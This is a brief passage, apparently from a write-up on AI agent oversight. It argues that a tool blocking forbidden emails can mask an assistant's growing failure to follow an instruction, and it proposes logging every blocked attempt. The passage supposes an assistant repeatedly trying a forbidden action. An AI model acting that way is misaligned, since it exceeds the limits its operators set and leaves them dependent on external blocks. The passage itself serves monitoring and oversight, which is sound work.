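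External enforcement can also hide a model's growing failure to follow an instruction, because the company sees no forbidden emails even if the assistant tries to send them every afternoon. The tool should log every blocked attempt and how much text preceded it. Only the first attempt in each session is good evidence of whether the original instruction still works, since the error message puts the rule back into the context.
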